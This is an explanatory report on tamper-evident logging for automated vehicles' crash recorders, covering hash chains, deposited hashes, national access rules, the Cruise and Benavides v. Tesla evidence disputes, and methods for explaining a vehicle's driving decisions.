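An older scheme, which doesn't use public keys, limits the damage a hacker can do by changing the secret key after every entry. The recorder replaces each key with its hash and erases the old one. A hacker who breaks in at 3 p.m. can forge everything from then on but can't recover the keys that protect the morning's entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), a paper on small connected devices, notes that such schemes need careful key management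 and that a checker has to go through the entries in sequence. Someone must also keep a copy of the first key to check the log. If the maker holds that copy, it can calculate all the later keys and forge any entry.

### Time stamps

Regulation No. 157 requires time stamps accurate to within one second. Two compliant cars could therefore record times for the same collision that differ by up to two seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 28 metres. The problem is smaller within a single log, because the log must indicate the order of entries with the same time stamp.

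A clock can also be badly wrong, through a fault or because somebody set it back. One answer is a trusted time stamp from an outside authority. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the recorder sends the authority the hash of an entry, and the authority returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. This proves that the entry existed by then, but the recorder could have written it an hour earlier. To establish the earliest time it could have written each new entry, the recorder can include the authority's previous statement in the entry, which it can't have done before receiving that statement.

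All this depends on a network connection. EU rules on EUR-Lex require time-stamping authorities to state the availability of their service, but when a car is in a tunnel, the mobile network is likely to be less reliable than the time-stamping service.

### Hash chains

If a recorder signs each entry separately, someone could delete a whole entry without disturbing the others. A hash chain links them. Let r(i) be the i-th record, H the hash function, and || the joining of two pieces of data end to end. The recorder calculates

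h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

and stores h(i) beside the record. Each value depends on every record up to that point. The first record has no predecessor, so the designer chooses a fixed starting value; the log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the word "GENESIS". To check the log, an auditor runs a program that recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

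A toy version can be worked through by hand. Each record is a five-digit number, with four digits for the time and one for the event: 1 for activation, 2 for a takeover request, 3 for the driver taking over and 4 for a collision. The previous hash is written in front of the record, and the remainder after dividing the resulting number by 97 is the new hash. The starting hash is 00. In the original log, the system issues a takeover request at 14:19 and the car crashes within the same minute. A forger changes the second record so that the driver appears to have taken over before the crash.

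| Entry | Original record | Number to divide | Hash | Altered record | Number to divide | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14021 | 0014021 | 53 | 14021 | 0014021 | 53 |
| 2 | 14192 | 5314192 | 47 | 14193 | 5314193 | 48 |
| 3 | 14194 | 4714194 | 91 | 14194 | 4814194 | 84 |

If the forger changes the record but leaves the old hash of 47, the auditor's program reports a mismatch at entry 2. Correcting that hash to 48 moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose hash should now be 84 instead of 91 even though its record hasn't changed. So the forger has to recalculate every hash from the altered record to the end of the log. In the toy version, the forger could instead look for a false record that also gives 47, since there are only 97 possible hashes. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, far too many for that search to be practical.

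A plain hash chain involves no secret, so anyone who can write to the memory can change a recorded value of 91 to 84, recalculate the chain and leave a log that passes every check. If the recorder also signs the hashes, only someone who holds the keys can do this. An auditor can catch that person only if someone else noted the original value before it was changed.

### Depositing the latest hash

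To make tampering detectable, the vehicle can regularly send the latest hash of its log to a third party, such as a regulator, an insurer or a public log. The hash depends on every entry up to that point, so changing any of them later would produce a different hash. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the log's contents.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on logs for AI agents, uses Amazon's cloud logging service to explain why logs need an outsider. The service has integrity checks, but users still have to trust Amazon as the operator, and they can't rely on that trust if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A carmaker would be in the same position if it defended a lawsuit with records from its own device.

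The operator of a large fleet can use a Merkle tree to deposit a single hash with the third party instead of one for every car. A computer hashes the cars' values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This value, called the root, is the deposited hash. With a million cars the tree has 20 levels, so an auditor needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to confirm that a particular car's value went into the root.

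Anything the recorder has written since the last deposit can still be forged. If the car makes a deposit only at the end of each trip, the record of the whole trip up to a crash can be forged. Making a deposit every minute limits this to at most a minute of the record, although that may well be the minute before the crash. The recorder should therefore also make a deposit as soon as it detects a collision, if it still has a connection.

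The third party could lose the hashes or side with the maker. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that public logs and time-stamping services each rely on a designated authority or group of operators. Depositing the hashes with two bodies whose interests differ would be a sensible precaution, since one unaltered copy is enough to expose a rebuilt chain.

### Entries that are false or missing

A hash chain with a deposited value proves that nobody changed an entry after that deposit, but not that the entry was true. Some lorry drivers in Europe have falsified the records of the tachograph, the sealed device that records their driving and rest times, by putting a magnet on its motion sensor so that it recorded a moving lorry as parked. A self-driving car's log is harder to falsify this way because the car has many more sensors, and an investigator can compare the log with images, wheel speeds and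 data from other vehicles.

Missing entries are harder to detect. If the software never records a takeover request, the chain links the entries before and after the request with no visible gap. Someone can also cut off the end of a log without breaking the chain, because the first 900 entries of a 1,000-entry chain are a valid chain by themselves.

Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries. A secure chip can keep a counter that only goes up, so if the counter is at 1,000 and the log ends at 900, an investigator knows that 100 entries are missing. If the driving computer numbers its records before sending them to the recorder, gaps in the numbering will also show which records were lost on the way.

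Another remedy is for the recorder to write a "still recording" entry at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. With one entry a minute, a ten-minute gap means that the recorder stopped, whereas without these entries it could just mean an uneventful drive. But in a memory that holds 2,500 entries, they would overwrite everything else within 42 hours of driving. The recorder would need separate space for them, or it could combine them with the regular deposits, so that the third party notices when a car stops sending them.

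Under Regulation No. 157, the driver can't activate the automated driving system unless its recorder is operational, and if the recorder stops working on the road, the system must ask the driver to take over. This deals well with accidental failures, but it doesn't help if the maker's software reports a working recorder while leaving out certain events.

The best way to check whether software leaves events out of the log is to stage some events and see whether they are recorded. The approval form for Regulation No. 157 has a line for whether the recorder's performance was verified after the approval tests. The recorder must also store the software version present at each event, so an investigator can load the same version onto another car, repeat the circumstances and see what it logs. A dishonest maker could program its cars to recognise a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions, so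 these checks would work best on ordinary roads and without notice.

### What secure logging costs in computing time

Hash chaining takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured 22.42 microseconds per event with hash chaining and 0.24 microseconds without it, over 10,000 events. Chaining therefore took about 93 times as long, but 2,500 entries would still take only 56 milliseconds. The test used one core of a server-class processor, which is probably much faster than the chip in a car's recorder. If that chip were 100 times slower, each entry would take about 2 milliseconds, still well within the 100 milliseconds between samples at 10 Hz. Signatures and deposits would add to this time.

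Losing entries when a computer is very busy may be a more serious problem. Zhao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that existing tamper-evident systems lose a lot of data under these conditions. Their system, Nitro, collects events inside the operating system's kernel without requiring users to recompile the kernel. It performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under high stress and 2 to 10 times better in real-world use, with almost no data loss.

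For a vehicle, the reduction in data loss may matter more than the speed. The driving computer could be at its busiest just before a crash, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether a missing entry was lost through overload or left out by the maker. Zhao and colleagues tested general-purpose computers, so a carmaker would have to repeat the measurements on its own hardware.

### What the rules leave to the maker

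Regulation No. 157 has one sentence on tampering, which requires "adequate protection against manipulation" of stored data. It gives data erasure as an example of manipulation and anti-tampering design as an example of protection, but it doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or deposited hashes. The maker presents its design to a technical service, a testing body that works for the approval authority. The approval form covers retrievability, a self-check of data integrity and protection against manipulation in a single yes-or-no line. An approved recorder could have little more than a password on its diagnostic port, or it could sign every entry and deposit its hashes with a regulator.

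Regulation No. 157 relies on UN Regulation No. 155 for general cybersecurity. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) covers cars, vans, lorries and buses with at least one electronic control unit, and an annex matches threats with mitigations. The annex lists access control as the mitigation for unauthorised deletion or manipulation of system event logs. This protects the log from hackers and owners but does little to protect it from the maker, which decides who has authorised access.

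Approval documents are kept much longer than the log. The European Commission's text of Regulation No. 155 requires the approval authority to keep the formal documents available for at least 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends. The maker may keep supporting material itself but must open it for inspection at the time of approval. Years after a car has overwritten its log entries, an investigator may therefore still be able to look up how the maker protected its recorders.

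Cryptographic techniques can become obsolete during the decades that cars stay on the road, so there is good reason not to name a method in a regulation. Regulators could still require that someone independent of the maker be able to detect any change to the log, which would rule out designs that rely entirely on the maker's honesty.

They could also ask makers to look for tampering after approval. DIAS's *Anti-tampering testing protocol for use in future type approval* (2022), from a European project on tampering with emission controls, proposed that makers monitor their fleets and follow up signs of tampering, and that third parties be allowed to supply evidence. Repair shops and insurers would probably be among the first to find altered recorders. If the evidence pointed to the maker, they would need to be able to report it directly to the authority.

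## Who may read the log, and how they get it

A sealed log helps investigators only if they can read it. They need a way to get the data out of the vehicle, a file format that independent software can open, an explanation of what the recorded values mean, and a legal right to all of these. An investigator who lacks any of them has to ask the manufacturer, which may be the company under investigation. After a Tesla killed a young woman in Florida in 2019, and after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, outsiders had trouble getting the most important data from the companies that held it.

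### From the vehicle to the inspector

Most cars have a diagnostic port below the dashboard, where repairers plug in their equipment. UN Regulation No. 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, requires the recorder's data to be readable through at least this port. If a crash has cut the car's power, an inspector may have to remove the recorder and connect it to a power supply on a workbench. For ordinary event data recorders (EDRs), American rules require each manufacturer to ensure that a retrieval tool is commercially available within 90 days of a model's first sale. Investigators can then buy the tool instead of relying on the manufacturer's goodwill.

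The new UN rules are less specific about how inspectors get the data. UNECE's draft guidance requires the data to be "readily available" through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, preferably an internationally recognised one, so anyone can build a reader. But the guidance applies whether the data are on the vehicle or off it, so a manufacturer could presumably comply by offering downloads from its own server. An inspector who downloads from the server, instead of plugging into the car and copying what it holds, gets what the company's software sends, and the company knows who asked and when.

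The draft guidance also provides access for people without any equipment. In a vehicle with manual driving controls, the dashboard display or another user interface must show data on when the driving feature switched on and off. A police officer could check this at the roadside, although data protection rules may restrict access to the time stamps. Without them, the officer would learn that the system had been on during the trip but not whether it was on at the moment of the crash.

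Vehicle inspection stations may need access as well. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, provides for periodic roadworthiness tests to check the driving system's functions and software integrity through an electronic interface. This applies only where the vehicle's technology allows it and the necessary data are available, so there could be many vehicles that inspectors can't check this way.

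Independent repairers have faced a similar problem for years, because carmakers can give their own dealers better access than anyone else. A 2026 text from the Council of the EU on diagnostic information covers the standard port, any other in-vehicle connection that the maker provides to its authorised repairers or uses itself for repairs, and the maker's remote access facilities. The text doesn't concern crash logs, but the same principle would suit them well. If the maker's engineers can read a file wirelessly, a crash investigator should be able to use the same connection.

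An inspector who has the file may still be unable to understand it. If an entry reads 07-02-19, the inspector might know that 07 is a takeover request but not whether 02 means heavy rain or a failed sensor, or whether 19 counts seconds or tenths of a second. The UN rules require the manufacturer to supply the key to these codes. It would be safer for the authority to obtain the key when it approves the vehicle, before anyone knows which interpretation will help the company in court. The manufacturer would need to update the key with the software, since a new version could reuse a code for something else. An authority could test the key by staging a few known events, such as a takeover request in a car park, and checking that the decoded log describes them correctly.

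### What the UN rules leave to each country

According to Chen and Hynd, authorised parties must be able to retrieve the data in a secure and standardised format. The UN rules let each country decide who is authorised, which is understandable because police powers, privacy law and rules of evidence differ between countries. As a result, police in one country may be able to read a car's log on request, while police in a neighbouring country need a court order for the same car.

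"Readily available" also has no settled meaning. It could mean within minutes at the roadside or within weeks of a formal letter. The working group on recorders planned to submit guidance on access in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that some countries wanted to finish the wider guidance document early, while others thought a changed timetable could jeopardise their national consultations. The World Forum is now due to consider adopting the document in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 may already have been in force for several weeks by then, so the first manufacturers to apply for approval could have only a draft to work from.

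In October 2026 the United Kingdom gave the UN group a list of flaws to correct in the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the list includes "Unspecified regulatory references for data retrievability". A manufacturer would find it hard to design an interface that meets requirements the text doesn't identify.

National laws currently answer the question of access in quite different ways.

| Law | Required data | How long | Who can obtain the data |
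|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, automated cars with a driver | Time and position at each change of control, takeover request or fault | 6 months, or 3 years after a crash | Traffic enforcement authorities; parties to a crash claim |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | 13 kinds of data, including speed, software status and commands from outside | The authority may keep its copy for up to 3 years after the vehicle leaves service | Federal Motor Transport Authority; parties to a crash claim |
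| Britain | Depends on the conditions of each vehicle's authorisation | Depends on the same conditions | Secretary of State; statutory inspectors |
| California | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | 3 years | Department of Motor Vehicles, through its control of permits |
| US federal law | No recorder specific to automated driving | No general period | NHTSA and the NTSB on demand; the vehicle's owner, for EDR data |

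### Germany: the keeper stores the data

Germany's Road Traffic Act treats cars with a driver separately from driverless vehicles. Its rules for cars with a driver mainly concern who was in control. The Act, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, requires the driver to take back control without delay when the system asks. The driver must also do so on recognising that the conditions for using the system no longer exist, or when this is obvious from the circumstances. The stored data include the time of every takeover request, so they are good evidence about the first duty, but they provide little evidence about the second. A court deciding whether the driver should have noticed a snowstorm would need weather records or a witness.

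This part of the Act leaves a later ordinance to specify where the storage medium is located and who must store the data. The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, must arrange for someone with a legal claim from a crash to receive the data. When the data are on a manufacturer's server, the keeper can do this only if the manufacturer cooperates.

The Act is clearer about driverless vehicles. Since 2021 the keeper has had to store the data and send them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request, and the manufacturer must build the vehicle so that the keeper can do this. The Act's list of occasions for storing data includes near-accidents, which the UN negotiators have left to their second phase of work. Germany set no threshold for near-accidents in the Act, which made the provision easier to pass but harder to apply.

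Giving the data to the vehicle's keeper can help preserve evidence that the manufacturer would not want to keep. A bus company that runs driverless shuttles, for example, may want to show that the manufacturer was at fault, so it has a reason to save the data. This advantage disappears when the same company builds the driving system and runs the fleet, as Waymo does.

Amendments that the Bundestag printed in 2021 require the vehicle's software to give keepers choices about how it stores and transmits data from the autonomous driving function. They also let the federal authority use non-personal data from keepers for traffic-related purposes in the public interest, except data on certain vehicles. Researchers could therefore learn from records that the authority first collected to supervise individual vehicles.

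### Britain: strong powers and unfinished rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on making companies answer questions. The Secretary of State can serve a notice requiring information from the company authorised to answer for a vehicle's driving, and can require people to attend interviews. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information it should have provided, and the offence is more serious if a death or serious injury follows. Individual managers can face these penalties as well as the company.

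The Act also creates statutory inspectors, similar to air and rail accident investigators. They can enter premises, take evidence and question people. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to assign blame. Engineers may speak more openly to an inspector who isn't trying to convict them, although they will still worry about how a claimant's lawyer could use the findings.

*Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, recommended that companies share safety data with regulators and investigators in agreed formats defined by the regulator. The centre consulted 32 experts from industry, universities and the public sector. Companies would also have to support "reasonable access to all relevant proprietary information" for a collision investigation unit. The unit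 would investigate serious incidents publicly and publish its evidence so that other companies could learn from it.

The public appears to support this. The centre cites a survey of 4,860 people in Britain in which 92% agreed that companies must make all data available to investigators after a collision. The question didn't mention any disadvantage, such as an investigator seeing where a passenger had been that week, so support for a specific law would probably be lower.

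Parliament went further than the centre recommended on investigators' access. The centre would only have required companies to support reasonable access, but the Act lets inspectors compel them to give it. There has been less progress on common data formats. The Act leaves them to secondary legislation, and Chen and Hynd describe their specification for the UN recorder as groundwork for future British investigations. The centre also wanted a joint committee on the ethics and safety of automated vehicles to give regulators independent advice, but the Act did not establish one.

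Two more of the centre's technical recommendations have no counterpart in the Act. The centre asked regulators and companies to explore data intermediaries, organisations that manage the sharing of commercially sensitive data between others. It also suggested federated learning, in which vehicles process data locally and send only the results. A regulator could use a similar method to find out how often drivers ignore takeover requests, by having each car report a count instead of collecting the trip logs. This works for fleet statistics, but someone investigating a particular crash still needs the log.

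Much of the British system is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full framework into force in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 the Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the remaining rules. Until ministers complete those rules, a company can't be sure exactly which data it must keep for a British inspector, or in what form.

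### California: permits as leverage

California's vehicle code requires a self-driving vehicle to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep them in a read-only format until someone extracts them with an external device. The company must preserve the data for three years. For images, the UN rules require only the 7 seconds before an event. But California's requirement doesn't cover the period after the collision, which mattered most in the Cruise crash.

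The state's power over companies comes mainly from permits. A company can't test or operate driverless vehicles on public roads without one, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend the permit if the company misrepresents safety information. A suspension stops the business immediately, whereas a large company can usually afford a fine.

Since July 2026, police officers in California who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The rule settles whom to ticket, but it does not give officers a right to read the log at the roadside.

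### US federal law and the Cybercab query

NHTSA can demand documents, inspect vehicles and require answers under oath, and the NTSB's crash investigators can issue subpoenas. Because manufacturers self-certify their vehicles, NHTSA generally uses its powers after a vehicle is on sale.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The cars have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors, but Tesla notified NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to examine the process and technical data behind the certification.

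NHTSA will consider how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that certain standards are not "applicable" to the Cybercab. A standard for a brake pedal could be irrelevant to a car without one, or it could contain a safety requirement that the car should meet in some other way. Under type approval, an authority would have decided this before the car carried passengers.

The Cybercab query concerns engineering and legal documents, not driving logs, and NHTSA knew what to ask about because the car's lack of a steering wheel is easy to see. But an agency that receives an incomplete account of a crash may not realise that anything is missing, and so may never use its power to demand the rest.

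A separate federal law, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, gives ownership of the data in an EDR to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's or lessee's consent or a court order, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that doesn't identify anyone. This right is useful to a driver in a dispute with a carmaker, but it does little for a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, because the operating company usually owns the vehicle.

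The federal definition of an EDR also excludes audio and video, so the Act does not settle who owns the camera images from an automated vehicle. It also doesn't clearly cover data that a car has sent to its manufacturer's servers. An ordinary owner therefore has the weakest claim to these images and data, which are the most informative evidence.

Federal law may change. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles, according to Sidley. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists data capture, reporting and governance among the possible chapters. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported adopting the UN's global regulation but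 warned that wider disclosure could put confidential business information and privacy at risk.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching just under 8 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

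Cruise's consultants later found that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software responded by moving the car out of traffic, which might have been sensible after a minor side collision.

Cruise met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV. The staff at the meetings did not describe the dragging. They planned to play a video and let the officials see it for themselves, but Quinn Emanuel concluded that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in several meetings from seeing the whole video clearly.

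The DMV gave a harsher account in its suspension order, stating that Cruise had shown footage that ended when the car first stopped and had not disclosed that the car moved again. The department learned about the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. In 2024 the company agreed to pay penalties of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and had not found that employees set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice to avoid prosecution, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a further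 $500,000.

With an independent right of access, the DMV could have copied the recording on the night of the crash. An officer who watched it to the end would have seen the car move, even if Cruise's staff hadn't mentioned it. A recorder that met the new UN rules would probably also have captured the dragging. If the car sped up and slowed down steadily, it averaged about 1.7 metres a second, half its top speed, and covered the 20 feet (6.1 metres) in about 3.6 seconds. The UN rules require images for 7 seconds after the event, which is long enough if the first stop was brief.

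Under existing law, however, NHTSA could have demanded the raw files on the first morning, and the DMV could have insisted on a copy instead of watching a video call. They relied on the company's presentation, perhaps because they had no reason yet to doubt it. A right of access would have helped much more if officials had routinely used it after every serious crash, whether or not they suspected a problem.

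### Benavides v. Tesla and the deleted file

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the end of a road at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

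Within about three minutes of the crash, according to forensic evidence in the lawsuit that followed, the car sent Tesla's servers a file containing video and other records of what it had been doing. The car then deleted its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only complete one.

The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator asked Tesla for data and received some, but not this file. The victims' lawyers asked for the file for years, and Tesla maintained that it did not have it. The lawyers eventually had experts examine the car's Autopilot computer, and the experts recovered traces of the deleted data and evidence that the upload had succeeded. Tesla then found the file on its servers. It denied deliberately hiding the data and said it had not realised it still had the data.

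The case went to trial in federal court in Miami in July 2025. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had not warned McGee to take over before the road ended. On 1 August the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company said it would appeal.

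An independent right of access would have brought out the evidence years earlier, but only if it covered the manufacturer's servers. A police officer who plugged into the car an hour after the crash would have been too late to find an intact file, and would also have needed to know that the car had uploaded it. A permanent entry in the car's log, giving the file's name, the time and the receiving server, would have made the file much easier for Tesla to find and much harder to deny.

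Earlier access would have spared two families a long dispute over whether the evidence existed, though it might not have changed the verdict on the crash itself. McGee, the driver, admitted to looking away, and the jury still gave him most of the blame.

The new UN recorder rules would not directly fix this problem, because Regulation No. 185 covers only automated driving systems (ADS) and Autopilot is a Level 2 system. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group has been discussing data on driver assistance for the next revision of the rules for ordinary EDRs. Even under the rules for automated vehicles, a manufacturer could design a car that uploads its crash data and deletes the local copy, as McGee's car did, as long as the data remained readily available.

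### Who should hold the data

In both cases the manufacturer held the data. This is the cheapest arrangement because the manufacturer already has the servers and engineers who understand the files. Heavy penalties for withholding evidence, like those in Britain, make it safer, but they deter a company only if someone is likely to discover the withholding. The DMV learned of the dragging through another agency, and the Florida plaintiffs found the missing file through costly forensic work. Many injured people could not pay for that work and might accept the company's word that nothing exists.

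A neutral trustee would receive data from vehicles and release them only to people with a legal right to them. When Germany was preparing its 2021 law, one proposal was for a neutral body with official authority to collect data wirelessly from a sufficient sample of vehicles. The body would anonymise the data before passing them on. Anonymised data would suit research and fleet supervision, but a crash investigator needs data tied to a particular car, so a trustee would also have to hold identifiable records under stricter conditions.

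Storage would not be a serious obstacle. If a million cars each wrote 14 log entries a day, at 100 bytes an entry, the logs would take up about 511 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. One triggering event per car per year, with 35 megabytes of images, would add 35 terabytes, and a small organisation could afford to store it all. Governing the trustee would be harder, because someone has to pay for it, stop carmakers or police from gaining too much influence over it, and protect a large collection of people's movements from hackers.

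A trustee could not supply an event that the manufacturer's software had left out. But once the trustee had a file, the manufacturer could not secretly edit it or lose it. The trustee could also tell a court whether a file had arrived, which would have settled the main factual dispute about the data in the Benavides case.

Reading the log directly from the vehicle does not rely on anyone's server. It is probably the best method for a police officer at the scene, and it lets an investigator compare the car's copy with the one the manufacturer provides. The method fails if the car has burned, if its operator has towed it away and restarted it, or if the memory is encrypted and only the manufacturer has the key. It also requires trained people. A small police force might see one automated vehicle crash a year and could easily damage the evidence by switching the car on again.

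For serious crashes, a combination would work better than any of these alone. The vehicle would keep a copy of the log, locked against deletion, and send another to a trustee or the authority as soon as it detected a collision. The manufacturer could also have a copy, since it needs the data to find and fix faults. It would already have given the authority the key for interpreting the data. Routine trip logs could stay in the vehicle, where fewer people would be tempted to look at them.

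Countries could require this without waiting for the UN negotiators. According to Sidley, the 1998 agreement behind Global Technical Regulation No. 26 lets governments adopt stricter rules than the global ones. A country could start with collisions that injure someone, where the case for an independent copy is strongest and there are few files.

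## Explaining why the vehicle acted as it did

Even a complete log may not show why a car crashed. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h began to brake one second after a pedestrian stepped off the kerb. The software may have detected her late, or detected her at once but predicted that she would stop, or delayed braking to avoid being hit from behind. The manufacturer would fix each of these differently, and every car with the same software may have the same fault.

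*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for explanations with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. An explanation of what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on would give investigators clues to the cause.

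### What counts as an answer

Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. An inspector needs a more specific and complete explanation that identifies the objects the software perceived, the rule or goal it applied, the options it rejected, and what would have changed the outcome.

Investigators were able to explain much of why an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing into the car's path. Uber's design also didn't account for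 pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it didn't brake for another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber could change each of these design choices, but investigators could not have identified any of them from the car's speed and braking alone.

People need different amounts of detail in an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues divide the audience into end users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) describes an experiment in which "why not" explanations improved people's understanding the most. Inspectors also often ask "why not" questions, such as why the car did not brake sooner, and they need to know about the rejected options to answer them.

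### Traces from modular planners

In a modular system, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan the car's path. The planner takes the detected objects, a map and the route as its input. Many planners generate several possible paths, calculate a score for each and choose the one with the best score. A trace is a record of these calculations.

In the invented trace below, the cost is 1,000 times the estimated probability of a collision, plus a penalty for discomfort.

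| Option | Estimated collision probability | Discomfort penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 30% | 0 | 300 |
| Brake gently | 5% | 5 | 55 |
| Brake hard | 0.2% | 40 | 42 |
| Move left | 4% | 15 | 55 |

When the car brakes hard, an inspector can see which options it rejected and by how much, and can calculate what would have changed the decision. For example, if the estimated collision probability for gentle braking had been below 3.7%, that option's cost would have been below 42 and the car would have braked gently.

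A trace like this is faithful, meaning that it lists the factors that actually produced the behaviour, because the planner chose by comparing these same numbers. However, it covers only the options the planner generated, so an empty lane to the right won't appear if the planner never considered it. The trace also doesn't explain the numbers the planner received. The 5% may have come from a neural network that misestimated the pedestrian's speed, and the inspector would need another method to find out why.

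### Checking behaviour against road rules

Programmers can also write traffic rules as explicit logic. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher did this in 2022 with RoTRA, short for Rules of the Road Advisor, which covers rules from Britain's Highway Code. The program receives facts about the situation and the car's planned actions, and returns the actions the rules call for, each marked as something the driver must do or only should do. Under the Highway Code, for example, a driver should give way to a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing and must give way once the pedestrian has moved onto it.

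An inspector can run such a checker on a logged scene without seeing the maker's source code, and can trace the result to a particular rule. To use it in another country, programmers would replace the British rules with local ones.

The checker depends on the facts it receives, so if the car did not detect the pedestrian, the checker would report that the car had no duty to give way. An inspector should therefore use facts from the images or other evidence as well as the car's object list. Vague rules are also difficult to program, since people disagree about what counts as driving with reasonable consideration. Rules may conflict too, for example when a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid white line.

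Compliance with a rule does not prove that the rule caused the behaviour. A car that stopped at a crossing may have stopped because the car ahead did. The inspector can draw a firmer conclusion if the planner queried the rule checker before acting and the trace includes the checker's output.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map over a camera image or other sensor data that shows which parts most influenced a neural network's output. One common method takes the image and the network and calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's output. The resulting map might show a bright patch over a cyclist.

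*Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden et al., 2025) reports on AITHENA, an EU-funded project on explainable AI for automated vehicles. The project produced saliency maps for camera-only object detectors and for a network that combines cameras with lidar. It found that a vehicle could generate these maps while driving.

A saliency map can help an engineer notice that a detector is responding to a shadow and not the person casting it, but it doesn't explain how the network used that information. A bright patch could appear over a cyclist whether the network triggered braking or classified the cyclist as no danger.

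Some saliency maps do not even show correctly which parts of an image influenced the network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues erased what image-recognition networks had learned by replacing their learned values with random ones. Some popular methods still produced almost the same maps, largely outlining the edges of objects. Before an inspector relies on a saliency method, the maker should show that its maps change substantially under this test.

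### Replaying the scene with one thing changed

In counterfactual replay, an engineer loads the logged scene into a simulator, alters one thing and runs it again to learn what would have changed the outcome. The simplest version alters what the car did and requires simulating only the physics.

Suppose the pedestrian stepped off the kerb 25 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) and braked after 1 second. The car's speed at impact is √(v² − 2a(d − vt)), where v is its initial speed, a its braking rate, d the initial distance and t the delay before braking. If the value under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

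| | Braking after 1.0 s, as logged | Braking 0.5 s earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left when braking begins | 11.1 m | 18.1 m |
| Dry road, braking at 7 m/s² | Hits her at 22 km/h | Stops 4.3 m short |
| Wet road, braking at 5 m/s² | Hits her at 33 km/h | Hits her at 13 km/h |

On a dry road, braking 0.2 seconds earlier would have avoided the collision, though a difference that small is close to the limit of what can be determined from a log with 10 samples a second. On a wet road, the car would still have hit the pedestrian, but with much less force. The calculation also assumes that she would have moved the same way whatever the car did, but she might have jumped back if she had seen it slow down sooner.

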